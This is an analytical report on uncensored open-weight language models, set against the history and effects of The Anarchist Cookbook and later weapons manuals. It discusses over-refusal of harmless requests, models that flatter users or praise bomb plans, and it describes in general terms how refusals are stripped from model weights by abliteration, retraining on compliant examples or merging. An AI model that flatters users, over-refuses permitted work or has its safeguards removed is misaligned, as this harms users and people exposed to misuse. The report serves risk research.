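# Uncensored language models and The Anarchist Cookbook: who wants them, and what they add to published material

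## What is an uncensored language model, and why is it compared with The Anarchist Cookbook?

An uncensored language model is a text-generating AI system that somebody has altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. It will usually answer a request for help with a bomb or a fraud, which an ordinary chatbot will usually decline. These systems start out as open-weight models, which companies publish as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral all publish such models, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on a single hosting site.

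People arguing about uncensored language models often compare them with *The Anarchist Cookbook*, William Powell's 1971 manual of weapons, drugs and sabotage, which sold widely and was full of errors. The comparison is usually meant to reassure people that a chatbot that repeats instructions for doing harm changes little, because such instructions have been in print for half a century. That may be right, but the argument combines several claims that need different evidence, and separating them requires some vocabulary.

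### Weights, and how a model learns to refuse

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the calculation runs. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), NPR reporter Huo Jingnan compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. According to 10a Labs, uncensored models most commonly have three to eight billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

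Developers set the weights in stages. In a long first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because both follow questions in ordinary text. Developers have not yet trained it to refuse anything.

Turning the model into an assistant takes further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they rate well. During this training, workers show the model which requests to decline and how. Developers then attack their own model with trick prompts and train it to resist them, which is called adversarial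 training.

All of this teaching is stored in the model's weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can add other protections, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or staff who close the accounts of abusive users. The download doesn't include these protections, and anyone who has the file can change the weights that produce the refusals without the original developer seeing it. The developer also can't undo the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that existing copies remain and users can pass them directly to one another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one.

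### How people remove refusals

10a Labs uses "uncensoring" to mean intentionally removing the refusals that training put into a model's weights, as opposed to removing outside filters. One technique is to retrain the model on examples in which it complies. Another is abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), which edits the weights to suppress refusals without retraining. A third is to merge an uncensored model with one that has another desired ability, such as stronger reasoning.

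Abliteration grew out of research into how safety-trained chat models refuse requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern across those numbers. Erasing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

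*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 sets of refusals and found that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions. However, steering a model along any of them shifted much the same balance between refusing too little and refusing too much.

Tse and colleagues note that once one capable team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, people with no particular skill can download and run it.

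### What an uncensored model is not

A jailbroken model is different from an uncensored one, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user words a harmful request to get past the model's training, for instance by posing it as a poem. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But a jailbreak takes some effort from the user, and the company running the model can soon train against it. An uncensored model doesn't require special wording, and later updates don't reach a copy on somebody's own machine.

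A base model also lacks refusals, but it never had any to remove. Some developers release assistants that refuse relatively few requests from the start. The technology news site 404 Media described a chat model from the French company Mistral that answered some questions about violence and declined others, with no obvious pattern. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also wear refusals away without anyone intending it.

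It is more important to distinguish uncensored models from models trained for a harmful purpose, for example on fraudulent messages or malicious code. That training may make a model better at the harmful task, whereas uncensoring aims only to stop the model from refusing requests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions both kinds of alteration together, as many discussions do, but a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

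Definitions in research papers vary too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of these models in cybercrime, defines them as any models without proper safeguards, which would include several of the neighbouring cases. In this report, the term covers only models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed or greatly reduced by changing the weights.

### Capability, disposition and uplift

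Suppose a developer trains a model to keep the endings of detective novels secret, so it declines when a reader asks who the murderer is. If someone then uncensors the model, what the reader gains depends on the novel.

Take a famous one. The training text contained the book and any number of discussions of it, so the model could have named the murderer all along, and now it does. Its capability, what it is able to do, has stayed the same. Its disposition, what it is willing to do, has changed. Now take a novel that came out after training ended. There is no ending in the weights to release. The uncensored model will no longer decline, but it will probably invent a murderer. Tse and colleagues make the same point about dangerous knowledge: if a model never learned something, no later user can switch it back on. (A user could still paste in the last chapter and ask about that.)

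Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the resources they would otherwise use. For the famous novel it is close to zero, because a reader can find the ending in an online encyclopaedia in seconds. The uplift is real for a forgotten 1930s novel that was in the training text but that nobody has summarised online, because the reader would otherwise have to track down a copy. Uplift is usually measured against a search baseline, which is what a competent person could find in public sources in a comparable time.

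Marginal risk is the equivalent idea for a whole society. Kapoor and colleagues define it for open models as the additional risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already create. In the example, it would be the number of endings spoiled because the uncensored model exists, beyond the many that encyclopaedias, older models and friends already spoil. Marginal risk depends on how many readers a model helps as well as how much it helps each one, so a little uplift for each of a million readers could add much more than a lot of uplift for one unusual reader.

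### The argument from the Cookbook

With those terms in place, the comparison comes out as an argument in three steps:

1. The information is already public.
2. So a model that repeats it adds little to what a person could do anyway.
3. So removing the model's refusals does little harm.

According to 404 Media, open-source advocates believe that language models simply present what is already on the internet. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system "akin to a search engine". Tse and colleagues, whose framework is for managing the risks of open release, accept part of this argument. They agree that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. The disagreement is over whether a given model fits that description.

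A maker of uncensored models told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model". This is different from arguing that the information is already public. It means that the model already had the knowledge, and that refusal training hid it without deleting it. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether a member of the public could find the same information elsewhere. If they could not, the refusal was the main thing stopping them, and the remark is a reason for concern.

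Checking whether information is public takes care, because "public" covers both the first page of search results and an old, paywalled journal article in a language the searcher cannot read. A fair test would compare the model's answer with what a search turns up, and have someone who knows the subject grade both for accuracy as well as content. The Cookbook was public and much of it was wrong, so finding a page on a topic does not prove that sound information is available. Without an explicit baseline, people can look at the same evidence and disagree completely. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of open models producing accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which is less alarming given that the same information is on the internet.

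Comparing texts cannot settle whether a model that repeats published material adds little, because that claim is about what people can do with the model's help. Of two people with access to the same facts, one may get further because a model picked out the relevant material and explained it. The direct test is a trial that randomly assigns people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a model, then measures what they achieve. The choice of task matters a great deal, because a written plan shows what someone has understood, while practical work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks. If so, a model could explain the information well without bringing its user much closer to carrying out an attack.

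Showing that removing refusals does little harm requires knowing what the refusals prevented. That means comparing the uncensored model with the original, including the original under a jailbreak, because a refusal that most attackers can bypass prevents little. It also means looking at what attackers have used and what defences they would still have to get past. Kapoor and colleagues propose a checklist in which an analyst should name the threat and the likely attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what open models add, ask how easily society could defend against the addition, and state the remaining assumptions. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those studies date from 2023 or earlier and cover much weaker models, so their findings are dated, but the criticism of their methods still applies. Kapoor and colleagues also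 note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Nor does a study's failure to prove added risk show that there is none.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a case in which open models made an existing harm easier to commit. People had used photo-editing software for many years to make sexual images of others without consent. Open image models, which people could tune to produce images of a specific person, removed the need for editing skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and pointed to real victims. The case doesn't establish how much risk language models add, but it shows that a model can add considerable risk even when the harm was already possible. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

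### Where a model is unlike a book

The Cookbook is a good comparison for how uncensored models spread. Nobody can recall printed books from private shelves or weights that people have downloaded, and the publisher of either does not know what people do with them.

The comparison works less well for how people use the two. A book can't reword a passage that a reader doesn't understand, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions, explain the same point more simply, and guess why something went wrong when the user describes it. This could matter most for someone who would have failed with a bad manual.

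Whether a model corrects its user's mistakes needs to be measured, though, and there is some reason for doubt, because training on human approval can produce models that pander. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku. The model calls it lovely and doesn't mention that the syllable count is wrong. Such a model can make a beginner more confident without making them more competent. It can also add errors of its own, which, unlike the errors in a famous book, no earlier reader has had the chance to point out.

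Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a US research consortium on counterterrorism, told NPR in an interview carried by WYSU that he was more worried about how chatbots can egg users on. He described the bubbly tone in which some abliterated models greet a plan to build a bomb, and asked listeners to imagine the user as someone with no other social connection. His concern comes from watching the models at work, and he offered no measurement of whether their enthusiasm changes what anyone goes on to do. If it does, the concern holds even though the information was already public, and the comparison with a search engine fails because a page of links doesn't praise the user's plan.

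## How accurate were the underground weapons manuals, and what harm did they do?

The comparison with *The Anarchist Cookbook* is reassuring only if the old manuals were mostly useless or did little harm, and people often assume both. The FBI specialists who examined the Cookbook in 1971 judged it more favorably than its reputation suggests. The evidence on harm is incomplete because nobody has counted the readers who tried the instructions and failed.

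### The Cookbook and its ancestors

Manuals of this kind are well over a century old. In 1885 Johann Most, a German anarchist living in New York, published a guide to explosives and poisons for revolutionaries. In the early twentieth century the followers of Luigi Galleani, an Italian anarchist in the United States, passed around a bomb-making handbook called *La Salute è in voi* ("Health Is Within You"). The material in both came from technical literature that was open to anyone. Their writers contributed by picking the dangerous parts out of dull sources and addressing them to people with a cause.

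William Powell did much the same during the Vietnam War, when he was 19 and angry about facing the draft. According to Powerbase's *The Anarchist Cookbook*, he did most of his research at the New York Public Library and took most of his information from US Special Forces manuals. His book's four chapters covered drugs, sabotage and surveillance, weapons, and explosives. He wrote it for the "silent majority" of Americans, not for existing militants, and later said its central idea was that violence is an acceptable way to bring about political change.

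Lyle Stuart, a New York publisher who enjoyed controversy, brought the book out in January 1971. Press cuttings in the FBI's file on the book (2011) record two defences of it. Stuart said that people like the Weathermen, a militant left-wing group, had called him to object that the general public shouldn't know these things. He answered that the young Weathermen who had blown themselves up in a Greenwich Village house would have survived if they had read it. Peter Bergman, who wrote the preface, said that a rebellious student would find hardly anything basic in it that he didn't already know. These defences are hard to reconcile, because a book that told bomb-makers little they didn't know would be unlikely to save their lives. Half a century later, people began applying Bergman's argument, that the information is already public, to chatbots.

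Worried citizens sent cuttings about *The Anarchist Cookbook* to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, who replied that the bureau had no control over what the mass media published. One correspondent in California advised him to get an adding machine for the bombings to come. A congressman and the White House asked the FBI for information. An internal reviewer saw a remote possibility that the book was a hoax but still called it extremely dangerous. The bureau also looked for legal grounds to stop the book's sale but found none, according to The Outline's *Read the FBI's review of 'The Anarchist Cookbook'*.

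The Anarchist Cookbook sold well from the start. In the first days, Stuart said that a printing of 6,500 copies was almost gone. A few weeks later, an FBI memo put the number of copies at 50,000. By 2016, total sales had passed two million.

By then Powell had been trying for decades to stop the book's publication. He became an Anglican in 1976, went abroad to teach, and later founded an organisation for children with learning disabilities. In a statement carried by the *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ*, he recalled asking for the book's withdrawal and being told that the publisher held the copyright, so the decision was not his. A new owner of the publishing house dropped the book in 1991, but people were soon copying the text onto the internet, and in 2002 another publisher bought the rights and went on selling it. Powell appealed publicly in 2013 for the book to go out of print, but it was still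 on sale when he died in 2016.

Anonymous writers added their own material to online copies of the book and circulated them under slightly altered titles. When journalists report that a suspect had "the Anarchist Cookbook", they may mean Powell's book or a text file that Powell never saw.

### How wrong was it?

The *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ* says the book contains "lots" of errors, such as a recipe for extracting bananadine, a drug that doesn't exist, from banana peel. Ann Larabee, who wrote *The Wrong Hands* (2015), a history of popular weapons manuals, calls the *Cookbook*'s ideas unreliable in Oxford University Press's *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook*. Powell himself expected casualties among his readers. He warned that the explosives chapter would "kill and maim more people than all the rest put together", according to a passage from Gabriel Thompson's Harper's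 profile of him, reproduced by Longreads (2015).

The FBI Laboratory analysed *The Anarchist Cookbook* early in 1971 and found it mostly accurate, though it tended to oversimplify. The drugs chapter mixed fact and fiction. The advice on electronic eavesdropping rehashed old techniques and exaggerated what they could achieve, and the pages on weapons were a very basic introduction to things that many other books explained. The explosives chapter contained some mistakes but seemed accurate in most respects. Its formulas "cannot be called incorrect but they are not always complete", so they could endanger anyone who used them.

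These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a trained chemist notices a gap in the instructions and fills it, while a beginner doesn't know that anything is missing. The same text can be broadly accurate for a chemist and hazardous for a beginner, and the Cookbook was meant for beginners. On explosives, the Laboratory's judgment deserves more weight than that of a website or a literary scholar, because explosives were its specialty. It thought that someone with a very basic background in explosives could use some of the explosives chapter to destroy property. "Full of errors" is therefore a fair description of parts of the book, but it overstates the flaws in that chapter, which worried people most.

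The Laboratory and Larabee agree that the book's material was not original. The Laboratory traced the explosives material to military publications and books already on the market. Larabee says that nothing in the book was new, and that it was put together from sources such as police books on bomb disposal and reprinted army manuals.

If the main fault of such a manual is that it is incomplete, though, the fact that it is already public is less reassuring. Someone who could tell a beginner what was missing would be adding something, even if every missing piece was in print elsewhere.

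### The manuals that came after

In *The Internet* (2008), Anne Stenersen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment surveyed the training material on jihadist websites. Almost all the manuals came from open sources, including American army field manuals and older explosives "cookbooks". The best-known collection held about 300 documents in Arabic, totalling some 10,000 pages. Veterans of the Afghan war wrote some of these, and internet activists with little or no battle experience wrote others. One forum member contributed a manual on nuclear weapons of nearly 800 pages and said he had studied the subject online for two years.

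Stenersen was cautious about whether the explosives manuals had improved, because she had not made the detailed technical comparison needed to judge. She noticed that manuals that looked new were often old texts in a new design, and that the sites' users showed little interest in better formulas. Most users were amateurs who wanted the basics in an easy form.

The exception was a set of 20 instructional videos, nearly all by the Lebanese group Hizballah, which were much better made than the rest and gave careful safety advice. Stenersen examined one group of these closely and concluded that an amateur with only the videos could not finish the device, but a person with some experience probably could. The FBI Laboratory had reached a similar conclusion about the Cookbook nearly four decades earlier, that it was most useful to people who already knew something.

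That may be changing. A later assessment on the website COJIT, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, concludes that training material has become more effective for teaching over about ten years, making self-study easier, especially for people acting alone.

### What the Justice Department found in 1997

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked the attorney general to find out how much bomb-making information the public could get and how far terrorists had used it. The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that this information was widely available. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely about bomb-making. The FBI's explosives unit had collected 48 underground titles, all easy to buy, and one committee member found more than 110 texts on a single website. Manuals for soldiers, farmers and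 road engineers contained equally useful information, as did popular journalism. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted building his devices from a Reader's Digest article that described a famous murder in detail.

The department also found reports of accidents among people who followed these texts. A member of an online discussion group complained that a recipe posted there had nearly blown his arms off. In Massachusetts, two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned when they tried instructions from the internet on a kitchen stove.

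It was harder to determine whether the manuals had been used in crimes, and the cases the department collected vary greatly in strength. In some, a manual clearly contributed. Three people in Oklahoma were following one to build a bomb when the FBI arrested them. Members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a poison, and were still discussing whom to attack when they were caught. One convicted bomber had consulted the Cookbook and similar texts in the library of a police academy.

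In other cases, the only evidence is that investigators found a manual. They found a copy of the Cookbook at the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who killed a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs, and manuals among the belongings of people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center attack. The department argued that possession is often strong circumstantial evidence of use. It also cited the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered literature that the suspects had obtained from the internet.

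An FBI survey found that bombings in the United States had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but it did not compare the trend with the spread of manuals. The department therefore had no data on what percentage of the increase, "if any", was due to the manuals. Its experienced investigators still expected them to go on playing a significant role. Reed (1996), in *Publishing Do-It-Yourself Munitions Books Increases the Risk of Terrorism*, also argued that such manuals threatened Americans' safety, even though the Constitution protected them. Congress later banned knowingly teaching bomb-making for use in violent federal crimes, a law that the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* summarises.

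The department's figures on nuclear threats show that having information about a weapon can fall far short of being able to build one. The department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Roughly half included sketches or phrases taken from public sources, including thrillers, which helped the people making the threats sound dangerous. To the department's knowledge, nobody had built a working nuclear device from published information.

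### From "linked to" to "caused"

If the police find the Cookbook in a bomber's flat, newspapers will report that the attack was "linked to" the book, whether or not he used it to build the bomb. He may have followed its instructions, or he may have tried them, failed, and then learned from a friend. He may also have used a different source and kept the Cookbook because he liked its politics, or bought it at 15 and forgotten about it.

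Writers have tied the Cookbook to the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, to the school shooters at Columbine, and to Jared Loughner, who tried to kill a member of Congress with a gun. Larabee calls this guilt by association. She says these crimes do not directly involve the book, and that investigators have very rarely proved that it led to any crime. Her claim may be a little strong, given the court cases the Justice Department lists, but it is right about the famous ones. According to Stenersen's *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (2013), McVeigh reportedly took ideas from right-wing literature, including a novel, and experimented on an abandoned farm.

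A confession, a suspect's notes, or a device that matched a particular text would be better evidence. The Kansas case had both a confession and a device that matched a Reader's Digest article, which makes it one of the strongest in the department's report. Even there, the bombing may not have depended on the article, because a determined person could have turned to one of the dozens of books in print or the hundred texts on one website. Removing any single source would probably have changed very little, but the case files can't show what would have happened if all of them had been hard to get.

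Owning a manual may still show what a person wants to do, which is why police and prosecutors care about it, but it does not show that the person is able to do it. For most owners it may not even show intent. The Outline describes the Cookbook as something rebellious teenagers own because it seems cool, and sales support this. If as many as 100 attackers had relied on the book, that would be one for every 20,000 copies sold. That many attacks would do serious harm, but owning the book would still be a poor predictor of carrying one out.

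The missing cases matter more. Investigators find manuals after an explosion or a tip-off about a plot. A reader who tried the instructions, failed and gave up will usually leave no record, and one who was injured may appear in hospital files as an accident. Leaving these people out makes the manuals look more effective than they were, but also less harmful, because many of the injured were probably readers themselves. The records will also miss some attackers who relied on a manual but read it in a library or threw it away. Larabee thinks that only a handful of readers in millions ever try the instructions, "and almost never effectively". That is a well-informed impression, but nobody ever carried out the suggested count.

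But she also notes that the Boston Marathon bombers used instructions from the first issue of an al-Qaeda online magazine, so "almost never" does not rule out catastrophes.

### What a recipe leaves out

Michael Kenney, an American scholar of terrorism, argues that even a perfect text would not teach readers everything they need to know. He spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts, and set out his conclusions in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Kenney uses the Greek word *techne* for technical knowledge that someone can write down in explicit steps, and *métis* for tacit knowledge, which he says also varies from place to place. Manuals pass on *techne*, but to gain *métis* people have to "put the book down and practice".

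Kenney compares two British plots. The men behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors. The men who killed dozens of people on London's transport system in 2005 were, in his words, petty criminals. The comparison suggests that reading and scientific education mattered less than training and local knowledge. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, and all of them knew the country they were attacking.

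Some of this knowledge has nothing to do with weapons. Two of the men originally chosen as pilots for the September 11 attacks were veterans of Afghanistan and Bosnia, but they struggled to rent an apartment in California. Kenney also points out that practice is risky because tests and rehearsals attract attention. Militants who avoid practising in order to stay hidden remain unskilled, and their mistakes leave evidence for the police.

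In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney concludes that the internet is good at spreading *techne*, or abstract technical knowledge, but not particularly useful for teaching the practical skill that comes from experience. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), from the same research, finds that militants learned mostly from hands-on training by other militants. Stenersen doubted that an online training course had much influence on the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The bombers had downloaded the course, but court documents showed that it was one of many such files. Even a jihadist strategist who wanted to move training into every home said that people should make explosives only under an experienced chemist's supervision.

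But Kenney studied networks whose members often had access to camps or experienced comrades, so their preference for a teacher over a text does not show what they would have managed with the text alone. Some attackers have taught themselves, including McVeigh and Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. Breivik's diary describes the work in unusual detail. He claimed to have spent 200 hours finding and studying instructions online, and then two months on manufacture. Stenersen concludes from his case that success requires high motivation, patience and intelligence, well beyond downloading a recipe.

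Breivik's example is consistent with the idea of tacit knowledge, because he spent those two months practicing. It also shows that a person with enough time and privacy can acquire the skill alone from public sources, though the difficulty defeats most people.

### A manual with a teacher

Stenersen studied an explosives course for beginners that a member of a jihadist forum started in a thread in April 2011. The member posted lessons, set homework, and answered questions in public and by private message, at first on behalf of a supposed expert. The thread received more than 19,000 views, but only 58 members posted in it during the month the course ran. Nine of them posted more than ten times, and six submitted answers to the exam at the end of the first part. The course stopped after ten lessons, when the instructor disappeared.

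Nobody knows who the students were or whether any of them built anything. Stenersen calls such courses an extremely marginal phenomenon, but she thought they had something the manuals lacked. A dedicated person who can do research doesn't need a forum, because ordinary open sources are enough. The course was for everyone else, and it removed what she considered a major hurdle for hobbyists, which was not knowing where to start.

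Stenersen thought the main weakness of these courses was that they depended on one or a few instructors, who were not always available, so interest faded. In principle, she thought, systematic remote teaching would make individual terrorism more dangerous than it was. A language model on a laptop doesn't have the weakness she identified, because it remains available.

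## Who wants uncensored models, and what do they use them for?

Nobody can count the people who use uncensored models on their own computers the way Stenersen counted the 58 people who posted in the jihadist forum's explosives course. Researchers instead count the models, the downloads and the programs that developers build on them. These counts show that demand is large and growing, but they are a poor measure of how many users mean harm.

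### How many models there are

Most counts of uncensored models cover Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Its *Models* page listed about 3.19 million models of all kinds in late 2026, and uncensored ones are a small fraction. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories, the site's term for the folders that hold a model's files. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number of models at more than 6,500 in July 2026. Other totals range from 3,471 to 11,598, mainly because researchers counted different things.

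| Count | What it includes | Method | Up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Any model without proper safeguards | Software inferred each model's status from its description and origins | July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories, including copies | Keyword search, then filtering by fixed rules | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Models with deliberately removed refusals | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
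| WYSU (NPR) | Abliterated models only | Hugging Face's listings | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three labels | Labels on the site | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

The highest total comes from the loosest definition. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Zilong Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 candidates from a site that held over 700,000 language models. They trained software on examples whose status they knew, then used it to classify the rest by each model's description, its training data and the models it came from. This method can find an uncensored model even if its maker never says it is uncensored. But the most downloaded model on the resulting list is an ordinary Mistral base model that nobody had uncensored.

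10a Labs counted only deliberately altered models, and separated the originals from copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Together they number 11,635, which is almost the same as the *Consiglieres* total by coincidence. Sokhansanj's total mixes originals with copies. The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably picked up some fiction models whose refusals nobody had changed, although a sample of 20 models did comply with harmful requests far more often than unmodified ones.

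The growth is clearest in NPR's figures, carried by WYSU, of about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Stokel-Walker's figure two months later was only slightly higher, even though it covered three labels instead of one. Including the extra labels should have added many more models, so the two counts probably used different counting rules.

The count of 3,471 originals is the best estimate of how many distinct models people had uncensored by early March 2026, though nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. At the pace of the preceding months, the number would nearly double by the end of 2026.

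### What downloads can't tell

The models listed in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in all. Seven ordinary models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, some of them older than ChatGPT, account for about 73 million of those downloads. Fewer than 8% of the listed models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the average is well above what most of them had. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads for a narrower set of models, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. At the time, a single ordinary Qwen model from Alibaba had 38.4 million.

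None of these figures shows how many people use the models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and somebody who rents a new cloud computer every day may download the same model every day. A hobbyist who tries five models in an evening and deletes them all counts five times. But a single download can also supply a website with thousands of visitors, and friends can share the files without Hugging Face recording it.

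Comparing downloads of two models on the same site is more informative, because repeated downloads inflate both figures. In late 2026, Hugging Face showed 1.73 million downloads for one uncensored version of a Qwen model and 7.52 million for the original. The uncensored version had nearly a quarter as many, which suggests that interest in uncensored models is not rare among people who run models themselves. But its name also advertises it for coding, so some people may have downloaded it for that and not cared about refusals.

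### Who makes and repackages them

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed refusals from a model and at least 1,011 that had repackaged the results. The two groups are mostly different people, as only 24% of those who removed refusals also repackaged models. Of the accounts that removed refusals, 61% published only one model, while 22 accounts produced 31% of all the models made this way.

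Repackaging means compressing a model's files so that it needs less memory, and saving them in a format that popular programs can load. Many people couldn't run the models without it. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with people who wanted a model converted. By September 2025, according to Sokhansanj, people had downloaded its uncensored models over 9.2 million times, more than a fifth of all the downloads in that study. Another of the three belongs to a student who has converted over 26,000 models. Only 6% of those are uncensored, so the student seems to be converting everything rather than campaigning against safeguards.

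Removing refusals used to require a working knowledge of how a model computes its answers. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates abliteration. 10a Labs counted about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About half of the people who used the tool stopped at one model, compared with around 70% of those who used retraining.

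The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounts for a little over half of the models published since its release, but about 155 a month show no sign of it, still well above the old rate of 89. Either something else also drove production, or some makers used the tool without mentioning it. The latter is quite possible, because 10a Labs couldn't tell how people had made 21% of the originals.

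People who make uncensored models seem to modify whatever open models are popular. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes most of the shift to the wide use of Qwen models and sees no sign of a general preference for Chinese ones.

New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The surge began months before Weidmann's tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to improvements in a popular program for running models on a personal computer. If that is right, use depends more on how easily people can get an uncensored model working than on how many such models exist.

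### What developers build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The rest included coding tools, storytelling and erotic role-play. Models by one developer, Eric Hartford, power 30% of the applications, largely because they are easy to install.

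A language model classified 411 of the study's applications, or 25%, as "explicitly malicious", and no human checked its classifications. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include things that harm nobody. All the other applications went into a category called "ambiguous", so there was no category for harmless applications, such as a program that summarises documents. The model may also have missed some malicious applications, because a criminal can describe a program innocently.

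Even if the 25% is accurate, it is a share of published projects, not of users. Most of the projects are small, and together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), or roughly seven each. All the malicious projects combined could have fewer users than one popular chatbot, or more.

GitHub is also a poor source on sexual uses, because a person who wants an erotic story needs a chat window and has no reason to publish a program. Only 92 of the applications, about 6%, are for erotic role-play or storytelling. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also covered commercial websites and identified 52 that ran on models it classed as uncensored. Their services included erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and help with hacking. One service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. Some of the role-play the paper describes sexualises children.

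### The reasons people give

Users often complain that ordinary models refuse harmless requests. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) reports that many customers complained in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 declined innocent questions about biology and computer security. Training a model to refuse more of the dangerous requests tends to make it refuse more of the harmless ones too.

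But complaints don't show how often this happens, because people rarely post about a harmless question that a model answered. Researchers can measure needless refusal by giving a model harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting how many it declines. The result applies only to the model they tested, so a user annoyed with one model may just need a different one. Uncensoring is a crude remedy, because it removes justified refusals along with needless ones. Users also can't uncensor Fable 5, because it is a closed model, so they would have to switch to an open model, and these are somewhat less capable.

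Another reason is privacy, since nobody else sees what a person asks a model running on their own laptop. Ordinary open models are just as private, so privacy alone doesn't explain choosing an uncensored one. But somebody asking about drug use or a sexual problem may want to avoid both leaving a record and getting a lecture.

Writers of fiction and erotica want material that many chatbots decline to write. WYSU reported that several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. Hartford argued in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*, that a novel may contain thoroughly evil characters, and a model that won't write them is no use to the novelist.

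Some people who work to prevent harm also want models that will imitate those who cause it. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models are useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. Hunter, the counterterrorism scientist, said that police might use one to simulate attacks. Both men spend much of their time on the dangers of these models, which makes them more persuasive than a vendor. Their examples support giving such models to security researchers and the police, but don't show that everyone should have one.

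Weidmann wants everyone to have an uncensored model. He calls safety training "censorship", and told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Hartford objected in his essay that safety training imposes the values of American popular culture on everybody else. He added that a program on his own computer should do what he tells it.

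The objection to outside control has some merit when the control is political. The second most "liked" model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is a version of a DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Few people outside China would call that retraining dangerous, but it removed only one kind of refusal, and most uncensored models are meant to refuse nothing. Someone can oppose companies policing political opinions and still want a model to refuse to help with a bomb.

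Weidmann's argument about power is the only one of these that requires unrestricted models to be available to everyone. A model with better-calibrated refusals would satisfy people who are tired of needless ones, a model that allows adult fiction would satisfy most novelists, and security workers could apply for special access. None of these would satisfy Weidmann, because someone would still be deciding who gets what. He acknowledges that criminals use the models too, which he told NPR follows from the models being tools.

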